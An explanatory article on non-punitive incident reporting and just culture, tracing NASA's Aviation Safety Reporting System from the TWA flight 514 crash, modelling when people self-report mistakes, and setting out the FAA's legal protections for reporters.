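# Non-punitive incident reporting and just culture

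## Why near misses matter and why they go unreported

Non-punitive incident reporting lets people who work with dangerous systems report what went wrong, including their own mistakes, without being punished, within limits they know in advance. An incident is any event that harmed safety or could have. An accident is an incident that causes serious harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Most such arrangements rest on the doctrine of just culture, under which an organisation does not punish honest error, does punish recklessness and intended harm, and tells people in advance where the line is. American civil aviation built the best-known system in the 1970s. Railways and hospitals later borrowed from it, and AI developers now face a similar problem, since their own staff see a model misbehave before anyone outside does.

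### Flight 514 and the warning before it

The American reporting system grew out of the crash of Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The Boeing 727 flew into the west slope of Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the primary account, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

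The flight had diverted to Dulles because of high crosswinds at Washington National. It was 44 miles out when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet. The minimum altitude on that stretch, as far as a waypoint called Round Hill, was 3,400 feet. The approach chart showed that figure in its overhead view, but the side view, which pilots use to picture the descent, omitted Round Hill. On the way down, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot figure and decided it did not apply.

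Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. The NTSB did not name the airline; CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), from the newsletter of NASA's reporting system, identifies it as United. Since January 1974 United's pilots had been able to report anything that bore on safety without giving their names, and the company had promised not to punish anyone over what it learned that way. The crew landed normally, went back over the approach, and realised that they had been down at 1,800 feet some 25 miles out, before Round Hill. They reported it. (A later account, *Early Warning*, has them seeing the mountain in good weather and correcting their reading of the chart. In the NTSB's account they found out on the ground.)

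In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Linda Connell of NASA gives the usual summary of what came next, which is that the airline quickly warned its own crews and nobody informed the other airlines. That is true, but the NTSB's account adds more detail. United contacted the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), at the Dulles tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles from the airport and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. United also went over the approach with several of its pilots, all of whom read the chart correctly, so it decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and no procedure of its own to change. It did send its crews a notice that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own and that they should check the other minimum altitudes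 before starting down. No channel existed to carry that notice to TWA's pilots, and whatever the tower had agreed to, the controller cleared flight 514 at 44 miles.

United's warning was one of several. The US Air Force had questioned these clearances in 1967, and TWA itself had written to the FAA on 1 July 1970 to call the ambiguity potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it cautioned controllers in an internal notice, which it cancelled the following June. At the hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding, but the NTSB did not accept this.

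### What a survivor can explain

Accidents alone teach little about human error. William Reynard, a lawyer who directed NASA's reporting system from 1980 to 1996, explains why in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Accidents are rare, so investigators have few cases to compare. The pilots are often dead, and those who survive have lawsuits to think about and may be ruined if they admit an error. Near misses happen far more often, the people involved can still talk, and in most cases nobody has suffered a loss to sue over.

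The two descents towards Mount Weather show that a surviving crew can explain what accident investigators may only be able to infer. For flight 514 the NTSB had the cockpit voice recording and the flight data, but it still could not say for certain why the crew failed to level off at 1,800 feet, or how the captain had tuned his navigation receiver. It could only infer that the crew chose 1,800 feet because they had given most of their attention to the side view of the chart. The board's five members split three to two over the cause. The majority pointed to the crew's decision and the unclear procedures behind it, while the dissenters saw no confusion of terms and blamed the controller and the pilot for each failing to do what the rules required. The United captain could explain that he had looked at the side view, seen 1,800 feet, and overlooked the higher minimum before Round Hill.

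A survivor's account is a much better guide to what that person was thinking than a reconstruction from a tape is for someone who died. It is still only one person's account, though, and Reynard, who ran the reporting system, had reason to think well of the people who wrote to it.

### The 300-to-1 figure

How much more often near misses happen than accidents is harder to say than safety posters suggest. A lecture slide from the University of Glasgow, Johnson, in *Incident Reporting*, sets out the standard ratio: 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Johnson calls it contentious but keeps it as a ballpark figure. (The shorthand "300 near misses per injury" is wrong even on the ratio's own terms, which give 300 to 30, or ten to one.)

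The ratio comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), and nobody can check it. Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) reports that attempts to find the underlying research failed. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the book, had only the earlier editions to work from. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Manuele also noticed Heinrich had revised the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

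Manuele objects more to the inference that cutting the number of small accidents will cut severe injuries in the same proportion, which he considers a myth. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which covers more than 25,000 establishments over 13 years, partly supports the link between small and severe accidents. Establishments with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death over time, though the association weakened as the incidents became milder. However, whether the numbers formed Heinrich's triangle depended on how the researchers sorted incidents by severity. The study did not test the second half of the theory, that small and large events have similar causes.

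Any such ratio is also unreliable because it is based on the near misses people report, not all those that happen. The share of incidents people report surely depends on how safe they feel reporting them, so a factory that sacks workers for admitting mistakes will appear to have hardly any near misses. Whatever the ratio, the case for collecting near misses requires only that some of them have the same cause as a future accident. The misread chart at Dulles is a very clear example.

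### From event to lesson

A near miss can help prevent future harm only if people notice it, report it and analyse the report, and someone with authority then makes a change. The reporter must also hear back, or there may be no report next time. Each of these five steps can fail independently.

Noticing a near miss is the easiest part of reporting to overlook. United's crew could have landed and never known about theirs; they found out because they reread the chart. About half an hour before flight 514 crashed, the captain of another airliner received a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed by a different procedure. That ordinary query was also evidence that the clearance was ambiguous. People are poor judges of which events matter. Reynard admits that his own staff could not say what a trivial report looked like, because a report that seems dull on its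 own may point to a real problem when read alongside others.

Fear of punishment mainly affects the second link, the decision to report. Witnesses told the NTSB that people had not reported unsafe conditions to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The NTSB's account gives no numbers. It also notes that the FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe instrument procedures around airports, so some people may have stayed silent because they had nowhere to send a report. Reynard reviews reporting schemes that began in the early 1940s and attributes their poor yield mainly to people's reluctance to describe their own errors to a body that can discipline them.

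*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) gives earlier evidence for this from an FAA programme for reporting near collisions in the air, where willingness to report depended significantly on whether the agency could keep reporters' names secret. Pilots and others who took part in an FAA study of near collisions also came to believe that the agency had manipulated or left out their data, a concern that a promise not to punish would not have resolved. When the FAA opened a general reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish reporters, most aviation organisations opposed it, and the agency had to ask NASA to receive the reports instead.

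United's analysis failed because asking several pilots to go over the chart tested only whether a pilot could read it properly. The crew in October had been expecting a different approach to a different runway and had to take in the new chart in flight. Manuele traces the habit of stopping at the individual back to Heinrich, who taught that unsafe acts by people cause 88 per cent of industrial accidents and that an investigator should settle on the first, most easily prevented cause. Manuele, who has reviewed more than 1,700 investigation reports, prefers the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming's rule that 85 per cent of problems lie in the system and are management's responsibility. That is another round number to treat with caution, but it fits the Dulles case far better. United was also working from a single report. If its analyst had also had TWA's letter and the Air Force's correspondence,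 it would have been difficult to attribute the episode to one captain's lapse.

After a hazard is reported, somebody still has to act on it. The FAA had told the Air Force years before the crash of TWA Flight 514 that it would require altitude information with approach clearances, but it changed its procedures so that controllers would give altitude restrictions on approaches of this type only after the crash. It also ordered airlines to fit a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, which the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* ranks as the most significant result of the accident. NASA's reporting system can alert whoever is able to fix a hazard, but it cannot order them to fix it. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016) counts 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and 939 replies. In 21 per cent of the replies the recipient had acted because of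 the alert, and in another 11 per cent had begun to. In 22 per cent the recipient disputed the facts, and in 12 per cent found too little information to act on.

Reynard treats the last link as necessary for a reporting system's survival, though it may look like a courtesy. People stop submitting reports when they see no result, and in his view few things are as frustrating as volunteering one's experience to a government body that asked for it and then hearing nothing.

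The United crew is therefore an awkward founding example for anyone who thinks that removing the fear of punishment is enough. The company had promised not to punish them and they reported the incident, but the warning was lost after that. The NTSB took a more hopeful view, praising the airline's programme and regretting that the incident had not been open to the kind of uninhibited reporting and investigation that might have spread the warning widely and in time.

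### The promises and their names

Reporting systems work on fear through a small set of promises. Writers often mix up the names, so it helps to fix them here.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event that harmed safety or could have done so | An airliner descends below the safe altitude, whatever happens next |
| Near miss | An incident that could have caused harm but did not | United's crew does this in October 1974 and lands normally |
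| Confidential report | The receiver knows who sent it and keeps the name from others | An analyst telephones the pilot with questions and never tells the airline who it was |
| Anonymous report | Nobody knows the name | A mechanic leaves an unsigned note in a box |
| Bar on use | The report itself may not serve as evidence against the reporter | The regulator may not cite the pilot's report, but may cite the radar recording |
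| Sanction waiver | A promise not to penalise someone who reported, even if other evidence proves the violation | Radar proves the violation; the regulator records it and imposes no fine or suspension |
| Just culture | Honest error goes unpunished, recklessness and intended harm do not, and everyone knows the line in advance | An airline retrains a pilot who misread a chart and dismisses one who flew drunk |

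People often confuse confidential reporting with anonymous reporting. Eisenbraun describes NASA's system as promising "complete anonymity", but also writes in the same article that its analysts telephone the people who file reports for more detail, which requires knowing who they are. The reports are confidential at first and become anonymous when NASA removes the names after the analyst has finished.

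The bar on use and the sanction waiver are both called immunity, but lawyers distinguish them as "use" and "transactional" immunity. Use immunity is in federal regulations, under which the FAA "will not use reports submitted to" NASA in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. The waiver is FAA policy and has conditions. The difference matters most to a pilot whose mistake is already on a radar tape, because the bar on use doesn't cover the tape and only the waiver can protect that pilot from a sanction.

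## The choice between reporting and staying silent

Someone who makes a mistake that nobody else noticed has an obvious reason to keep quiet. According to Scientific American's *Health Care Professionals Make Mistakes, and That's Okay*, managers in many health care organisations punish employees who report their own mistakes, while those who hide them get away with it. The strength of the incentive to stay silent depends largely on how likely the mistake is to come out anyway. A small model of the decision makes it possible to compare the promises that reporting systems offer.

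### A model of the decision

Let q be the chance that someone discovers an unreported event anyway, and P the penalty if they do. Let R be the total penalty a person can expect after reporting, c the effort of making the report, and b whatever benefit the person sees in it. Staying silent costs qP on average, and reporting costs R + c − b. A self-interested person therefore reports when

R < qP + b − c

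The right-hand side is the largest penalty for reporting that the person will put up with.

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude. The penalty if caught is $10,000, reporting takes $50 worth of effort, and the pilot values the benefit of reporting at $20. If nobody else seems to have noticed, q, the chance of being caught without reporting, might be 0.02, and the largest penalty the pilot will accept for reporting is 200 + 20 − 50 = $170. If a controller was watching on radar, q might be 0.6, and that figure rises to $5,970. An authority that imposed a flat $1,000 fine on everyone who reported would receive a report of the second event but not the first. Fear of punishment therefore deters reporting most when nobody else saw the event, which is also when a report is most valuable, because there is no other way to learn of it.

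| What happens to people who report | R if q = 0.02 (limit $170) | R if q = 0.6 (limit $5,970) | Which events the pilot reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | $10,000 | $10,000 | Neither |
| Flat reduced penalty | $1,000 | $1,000 | Only the one on radar |
| Bar on use alone | $200 | $6,000 | Neither |
| Sanction waiver | $0 | $0 | Both |

In the third row, the bar on use does not cover other evidence, which turns up with probability q whether or not the pilot reports, so R = qP, or $200 for the unseen event. This is $30 too much, so the pilot stays silent. The same is true at every value of q, because qP appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving only b and c. A bar on use makes reporting no more dangerous than silence, so the decision depends only on whether reporting is worth the effort. A simpler form that took $15 of effort would be enough to make the pilot report.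 A sanction waiver gives the pilot a further reason to report, because it removes the average loss of $200 or $6,000 that the pilot would face by staying silent.

The calculation also assumes that a report doesn't lead anyone to the other evidence. Graff Zivin and Pfaff (2004), in *To err on humans is not benign*, base their analysis of medical errors on the opposite assumption, that a hospital is more likely to face penalties for a given error if it has a reporting system. They compare asking hospitals to report under American malpractice law to asking a club of tax evaders for its membership list. If the pilot's report prompts someone to pull the radar recording, and the chance of discovery rises from 2 to 5 per cent, R becomes $500 even if nobody cites the report.

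An authority can also get more reports by raising q. After the FAA changed its internal policy on possible pilot deviations, pilots began to receive warning letters about events they would once have dismissed, according to Flying's *Keep those NASA forms handy*. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, advised its members to report even the most minor departure from a controller's instructions. The columnist expected anxious pilots and a flood of trivial reports. The inequality also predicts more reports, but the extra ones mostly concern events that controllers have already seen. They may add the pilot's valuable explanation, but they do little to uncover altitude errors that controllers missed.

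### The deterrence objection

The usual objection to offering everyone a waiver is that people will take less care if they can escape punishment by filling in a form. A similar worry prompted a dispute in 1979 over immunity for pilots who reported to NASA. In the example, a pilot who breaks a rule in view of the radar faces an expected penalty of $6,000 without a waiver. With a waiver, the pilot loses $30, the amount by which the effort of reporting exceeds its benefit.

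Economists who study law enforcement propose charging people who report a reduced penalty instead of none. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give the standard version in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*; Arun Malik had independently analysed self-reporting in pollution control. In their model, a person commits a harmful act if the gain from it exceeds the expected penalty. If the penalty for reporting is equal to the expected penalty, qP, or slightly less, violators will report. Deterrence is unchanged because they pay about what they would have expected to pay anyway. The authority saves money because it only has to investigate people who don't report, and people who dislike risk benefit from swapping an uncertain large penalty for a certain small one.

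Once the effort and benefit of reporting are included, the right charge in the pilot example is just under $170 for the unseen event and just under $5,970 for the one seen on radar. The discount is much larger for the event that was harder to detect. Kaplow and Shavell make the same point about the police, who should offer a big reduction to someone who confesses before the police have any evidence and a small one to someone who confesses when the case is nearly complete. They think real discounts are often too small to get people to come forward. They also expect the argument to apply inside companies, where an employer might go easier on staff who admit to pilfering than on those it catches.

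I find no fault with the arithmetic, but it requires the authority to know q.

The pilot knows whether anyone was watching, but the authority often doesn't, so it has to set one charge for everybody. If it sets the charge just under $170, both events are reported, but breaking the rule in full view of the radar now costs $200 instead of $6,000. If it sets the charge just under $5,970, it preserves deterrence, but the unseen event goes unreported. Innes (2000) analyses this case in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* and concludes that the best scheme draws reports only from violators with a high enough risk of being caught. That may be sensible for policing, but it is nearly the opposite of what a safety programme needs.

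*Self-Reporting and Ex Post Asymmetric Information* (Feess and Heesen, 2002) considers violators who learn their chance of detection only after the act. Suppose the penalty if caught is $10,000, and a pilot about to break a rule thinks the chance of detection, q, is equally likely to turn out to be 0.02 or 0.6. Without a reporting scheme, the expected penalty is $3,100. With a flat $1,000 charge for reporting, the pilot can stay silent if q is 0.02 and report if it is 0.6, which lowers the expected penalty to $600. Violations will therefore rise unless the authority steps up enforcement. Feess and Heesen find that society gains from self-reporting even if the authority has to keep violations at their old level.

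The economists' case also rests mainly on saving enforcement costs, and that saving can disappear for hidden events. Kaplow and Shavell allow for the administrative cost of handling penalties. If an investigation costs $1,000, handling a case costs $100 and q is 0.02, each confession on average saves $20 of investigation and adds $98 of administration. The better reason to want such reports is that somebody can act on them. Innes (1999) makes a point closer to the concerns of safety programmes in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*: firms that do not report their pollution clean it up only if the authority catches them, so a scheme that brings in reports earlier also gets the pollution cleaned up earlier. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that people who report do not spend effort on avoiding detection.

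### Slips and shortcuts

All of these models concern people who respond to penalties, and the deterrence objection is only as strong as that response. The United crew who descended too early towards Dulles had misread a chart. They had not weighed the benefit of flying low against the risk of a fine, so a larger fine could not have deterred them in that way. Punishment might still encourage care beforehand, such as a longer look at the chart, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument does extend to firms that take precautions against accidental spills. But the effect on unintended slips is surely weaker, and airline pilots already have a strong reason to be careful, since a crash could kill them.

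By contrast, a mechanic who deliberately skips an inspection to finish early has made the kind of choice described in the models. A waiver that covered this would let the mechanic save the time and escape the penalty by filing a form, so an authority has good reason to exclude deliberate violations. But the exclusion can also discourage honest reports, because a reporter must now consider the chance that someone will mistake a slip for recklessness. For the unseen event in the example, a 1.7 per cent chance of losing the waiver and paying the full $10,000 raises R to $170, which is enough to keep the pilot from reporting. It is therefore very important that people know in advance which acts the waiver excludes.

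Employers may tolerate shortcuts that save them trouble. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) models an employee who can skip time-consuming safety rules and an employer who can either write a contract that prevents this or let it happen. In this model, when the employee confesses before an accident, the authority should reduce the company's penalty and, if the employee is neutral towards risk, waive the employee's own. The waiver makes the shortcut more tempting to the employee, but overall deterrence can still rise because it becomes harder for employer and employee to collude. The result assumes that the employer can influence the employee's behaviour through pay, which is a strong assumption in a hospital or a control tower. Still, it shows that a waiver for individuals need not weaken deterrence if the organisation remains liable.

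Graff Zivin and Pfaff likewise keep the organisation liable. They worry that barring courts from seeing error reports would make it harder for injured patients to win compensation, let hospitals shield incriminating evidence by putting it in the reports, and give hospitals less reason to prevent errors. They propose instead a lower penalty for hospitals that make an effort to report. Leaving aside damage to reputation, if a reporting hospital is four times as likely to face a penalty for a given error, its penalty should be a quarter as large. This effort is hard to measure, however. A hospital could set up a reporting system and run it so badly that it finds nothing, and a court would have to estimate how much the system had raised the chance of detection.

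### Evidence from pollution control

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, which lets researchers test some of this. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution over what they disclosed. Both results fit the inequality, since recent enforcement presumably raises a company's estimate of q and immunity lowers R. However, *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that the typical violation disclosed under the policy was relatively minor, and more likely to involve a failure to file reports than an emission, though nobody can count the violations that companies didn't disclose.

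The evidence on legal protection is mixed. Some American states have passed privilege laws, which shield a company's environmental audits from use against it, and immunity laws, which reduce or remove penalties for violations it discloses. These roughly correspond to a bar on use and a sanction waiver. *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Widyawati, 2011) found that neither had a statistically significant effect on companies' incentives to audit themselves. Privilege laws were associated with worse compliance with the Clean Air Act, which lends some support to Graff Zivin and Pfaff's worry, while immunity laws had no significant effect on compliance. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance, even as regulators moved inspections elsewhere, though firms that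 volunteer may already have been planning to improve. All these studies concern companies with lawyers, so they are only a rough guide to how a nurse or a pilot will behave.

### Why report counts mislead

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting share, the fraction of incidents that people report. Suppose an airline has 1,000 incidents in a year and its staff report 10 per cent of them, which gives 100 reports. The next year it introduces a waiver and fixes some hazards. Incidents fall by a fifth to 800, but the reporting share rises to 30 per cent, so reports more than double to 240. If staff were frightened, incidents could instead rise to 1,200 while the reporting share fell to 5 per cent. The airline would then receive only 60 reports, and a manager who looked only at the total would think that year the safest of the three.

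Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times finding that one kind of near miss in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, with no way to tell whether safety had worsened or reporting had increased. Telling the two apart requires a count of incidents that does not depend on people's willingness to report them. In hospitals, researchers can review medical records or watch staff at work. Compared with these methods, voluntary reports capture only a portion of the harm and may miss serious events, according to Healthcare Value Hub.

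The mix of reported incidents can be misleading, as well as their total number. If half of an airline's incidents happen within radar coverage and half outside it, a flat $1,000 charge will bring in reports of only the first half. An analyst who treated the reports as a fair sample would conclude that incidents happen mainly within radar coverage.

### What the model leaves out

People do not usually sit down and estimate q, and Kaplow and Shavell accept that some will misjudge it or fail to realise that they have broken a rule at all. More seriously, several things that matter to reporters are outside the control of whoever sets the penalties. Shame is one. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on nurses and incident reporting,

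 found fear of losing social standing and professional reputation alongside fear of legal action and lost income. A waiver can remove the last two at best. If the pilot in the example would pay $200 to avoid the embarrassment, the unseen event stays hidden even with a full waiver.

Loyalty matters most when someone else made the mistake. A witness usually faces no penalty for silence, so qP is zero, and the witness weighs only the effort and benefit of reporting and the prospect of getting a colleague into trouble. A promise that protects only the person who files the report does not remove that last concern. But many people report because they see it as a professional duty, even when the inequality predicts silence.

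In the model, a reporter who doubts that anything will change sees a smaller benefit, b. The nursing review recommends feedback on reports along with support from managers, and in the example feedback can matter as much as immunity. Even with a full waiver, the pilot will not report an event with less than a 0.3 per cent chance of discovery, because the $30 of net effort outweighs the penalty avoided. People report events this unlikely to be discovered only if they think reporting will do some good or feel that they ought to.

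## How NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. It replaced a programme that the FAA had started a year earlier and run itself. Under that programme's founding circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a single report within five days of an incident protected everyone involved from disciplinary action, including people who had not filed it. The protection did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

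### From the FAA to NASA

Pilots and controllers distrusted the programme because reports went to a study group at the headquarters of the FAA, which could suspend a pilot's licence. Anyone who wanted anonymity had to tick a box on the form, and the FAA offered it only "to the extent permitted by law". The circular also left open whether the agency could use a report as evidence if it later decided that the flying had been reckless. In the decision model, the waiver nominally cut R to zero, but it did so in practice only if the pilot could rely on the FAA to agree that the event was an honest mistake.

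Reynard recalls that these misgivings soon became obvious, and the FAA turned to NASA, a research organisation that could neither fine a pilot nor suspend a licence. NASA's researchers studied human error in flying and wanted the data. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 August 1975, and on 15 April 1976 reports began going to NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the circular that announced the handover, also settled that the FAA could still discipline a reckless pilot, but only on evidence it had obtained independently of the report.

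The FAA still pays for collecting and analysing the reports, while NASA pays for the director. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, presents NASA's funding of the director as a safeguard of the system's independence. NASA also set up an advisory committee with members from across aviation. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, gives this committee most of the credit for the system's wide acceptance because its members argued for the system within their own unions and associations.

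Early figures suggest that reporters trusted NASA. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, found that about 99 per cent of reporters in the first three months gave enough detail for an analyst to contact them. The team concluded that reporters were not worried about exposure. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because pilots also had a practical reason to identify themselves. NASA needed an address to send back the slip proving that they had reported. Still, people who expected NASA to pass their names to the FAA would probably not have given them.

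### What happens to a report

*General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (NASA CALLBACK, August 2026) includes a report from a private pilot flying alone up the Big Sur coast in California. The pilot needed radio contact with a controller before crossing the controlled airspace around Monterey, but called at least four times and got no answer. The pilot descended to 1,300 feet to pass under the outer ring of that airspace, then turned to follow the shoreline to avoid flying a single-engine aircraft far from land. This took the aircraft half a mile into the core, where the controlled area reaches down to the ground. The pilot noticed, turned round and left in about a minute, and no controller called about it.

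The pilot blamed a loss of awareness while flying low over water, the decision to fly under the ring when it was possible to fly over it, and years of poor radio reception south of Carmel. The pilot proposed a new transceiver on a ridge as the remedy. At best, a controller's log might have shown that an aircraft entered the area, but not why.

An ASRS report starts as a paper or online form. A strip across the top has spaces for the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers, and for the date, time and type of event. The section below has boxes for details such as altitude and weather, and a space for the reporter's account.

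According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to December 2023, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen every report within five working days. They look for reports of accidents and crimes, which the system does not protect. Accident reports go to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, both with the reporter's name still attached. In the system's first three months, Billings and colleagues forwarded 12 accident reports. They also asked NASA's lawyers whether one other report described a crime, and the lawyers said it did not. The form carries a warning not to use it for accidents or crimes, and Reynard says that NASA tells reporters when it has had to pass a report on.

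**Urgent hazards.** The analysts also look for hazards that need fixing quickly. If they find one, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever has the authority to act. It sends an Alert Bulletin for more urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones, and it raises some of both in a monthly conference call with the FAA. In 2023 an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger, better-placed painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for part of the taxiway.

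One of the earliest alerts concerned a misunderstanding much like the one behind the crash of flight 514. A controller cleared an aircraft descending towards Philadelphia to cross a point called Bucktown at 6,000 feet. The next controller told the crew to maintain 5,000 feet but did not mean to cancel the earlier restriction. Reports suggested that neither pilots nor controllers were sure whether such restrictions still applied after a handover. The FAA had sent controllers a notice about this in March 1976, and it later sent another. The Air Transport Association (the airlines' trade body) and several airlines also took action.

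NASA keeps a basic record of every report and combines reports of the same event, such as a pilot's and a controller's accounts of one near collision. Analysts then choose which events to analyse in full. According to Connell, five kinds always qualify: near collisions in the air, controlled flight towards terrain, critical equipment problems, critical conflicts on the ground, and loss of control. United's descent towards Mount Weather would have qualified automatically, while an analyst would have had to decide whether the Monterey report did.

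An analyst who needs to know more can telephone the reporter. The team made over 150 such calls in the first three months, or about one for every ten reports. Reynard explains that the analysts may not check an account with anyone else. In the Monterey case, an analyst could ask the pilot about the radio settings but could not ask the control centre whether it had received the radio calls, because that might have revealed who had reported. NASA therefore does not verify the reports it publishes.

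**De-identification.** Once the analyst has no more questions, NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to the reporter without keeping a copy. According to Reynard, the envelope in his time also held a letter of thanks, two blank forms, the latest CALLBACK and sometimes a short personal note from the analyst. Staff remove the names of people and companies from the text, along with anything that identifies the aircraft. In CALLBACK an airport often becomes "ZZZ" and an aircraft "Aircraft X". Monterey kept its name, presumably because readers need the location to make use of a complaint about radio reception. NASA eventually destroys the original report, whether paper or electronic.

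**Coding and publication.** The analysts code the event in standard categories, so that someone can later search for, say, every altitude error that followed a handover between controllers. Reynard's analysts also coded how the people involved recovered, which helps explain why the event was an incident and not an accident. After a final check, the record goes into a database that anyone can search. A few reports also appear in CALLBACK, the monthly bulletin that NASA has published since 1979. CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts over 420,000 searches of the online database since 2006 and typically more than 1.5 million reads of the bulletin a year. Seeing other people's reports in print is probably the best evidence most reporters get that somebody reads theirs.

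### The two legal protections

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 91.25) bars the agency from using reports made to NASA, or any "information derived therefrom", in enforcement actions. The rule makes an exception for information about accidents and crimes.

The protection also covers information derived from a report, because a report might lead the FAA to other evidence. If an alert about radio reception near Monterey led an FAA inspector to wonder who had flown there, the inspector could not base a case on what the alert had revealed. The inspector would also have little information to work with, because the FAA has agreed not to ask NASA for reports or identities, and NASA has agreed not to provide them.

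The sanction waiver is in an advisory circular, AC 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA lists this version, dated 2 April 2021, as active, and NASA's CALLBACK was still citing it in April 2026. The circular expressly lacks the force of law, so the waiver is a weaker kind of commitment than the bar on use. The FAA treats a report to NASA as a sign of "a constructive attitude" and will impose neither a civil penalty, meaning a fine, nor a suspension of the person's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

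1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under section 44709 of Title 49 of the United States Code that discloses a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person violated aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they completed a written report and delivered or posted it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

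The waiver leaves any finding of violation in place, according to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, an article from a law firm. That finding then counts under the third condition, so a pilot who has received the waiver once generally cannot rely on it again for five years. Filing a report does not count, so someone who is unsure whether they broke a rule loses nothing under this condition by reporting.

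The stamped strip serves as the reporter's proof under the fourth condition. In 1976 the FAA could also ask NASA whether anyone had reported a particular event, because NASA kept a file of each incident's date, time, place and type, without names, for about 45 days. The FAA asked 169 times in the first three months, and NASA had a report in 16 cases. Billings and colleagues concluded that the waiver was having at most a small effect on enforcement. From these figures, it also seems that most people were reporting events the FAA was not pursuing. Under the decision model, they would do this only if they saw some benefit in reporting. However, this is weak evidence about how willing pilots were to confess, because a third of the reports came from controllers and many described a hazard rather than a violation.

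(The waiver has been narrower since 1979, and controllers now come under a separate programme.)

### Two pilots in restricted airspace

Suppose two pilots fly into the same restricted area on the same afternoon. One has misheard a clearance, while the other knows the area is closed but cuts through it to save ten minutes. Nobody is hurt, radar records both flights, and both pilots send NASA a truthful report within a week. Neither has a violation on record, and entering this area deliberately is not itself a crime.

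| | Pilot who misheard the clearance | Pilot who entered on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does NASA remove the name and return the strip? | Yes | Yes |
| May the FAA use the report as evidence? | No | No |
| May the FAA use the radar recording? | Yes | Yes |
| May the FAA make a finding of violation? | Yes | Yes |
| May the FAA impose a fine or suspension? | No | Yes |

NASA handles the two reports in the same way, and the bar on use covers both. Neither protection stops the FAA from opening a case, and Air Facts Journal notes that the agency usually has other information that prompts an investigation, in this case the radar recording. The pilot who misheard avoids the penalty by showing the FAA the stamped strip. The pilot who took the short cut also has a strip but can't use it to avoid the penalty, because the violation was deliberate.

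However, the FAA has to work out which pilot acted deliberately without reading either report. The pilot who took the short cut may have written to NASA, "I knew it was closed", but the FAA cannot use that admission. It needs other evidence of intent, such as a recording of a controller warning the pilot to stay out. Without such evidence, a pilot who lies to the FAA about mishearing a clearance may get the waiver. The innocent pilot worries that the FAA will not believe the truth, but a frank report to NASA at least cannot strengthen the FAA's case, because the FAA cannot use it.

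Changing a few facts changes the outcome:

- If the pilot who misheard the clearance had a finding of violation from four years ago, the waiver would not apply and the FAA could impose the usual penalty. It still could not use the report.
- If that pilot posted the report on the twelfth day, having known about the mistake from the start, the result would be the same.
- If the flight had ended in a collision, NASA would send the report to the NTSB and the FAA with the pilot's name on it. Neither the bar on use nor the waiver would apply.

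### Volume and depth of analysis

In its first three months, the ASRS received 1,464 reports, 57 of which did not fit its purpose. It issued 130 alert bulletins and had received answers to 108 by mid-August. In 70 of these cases, the recipient had fixed the problem, was fixing it or planned to, though in 19 of them the work had begun before the bulletin arrived.

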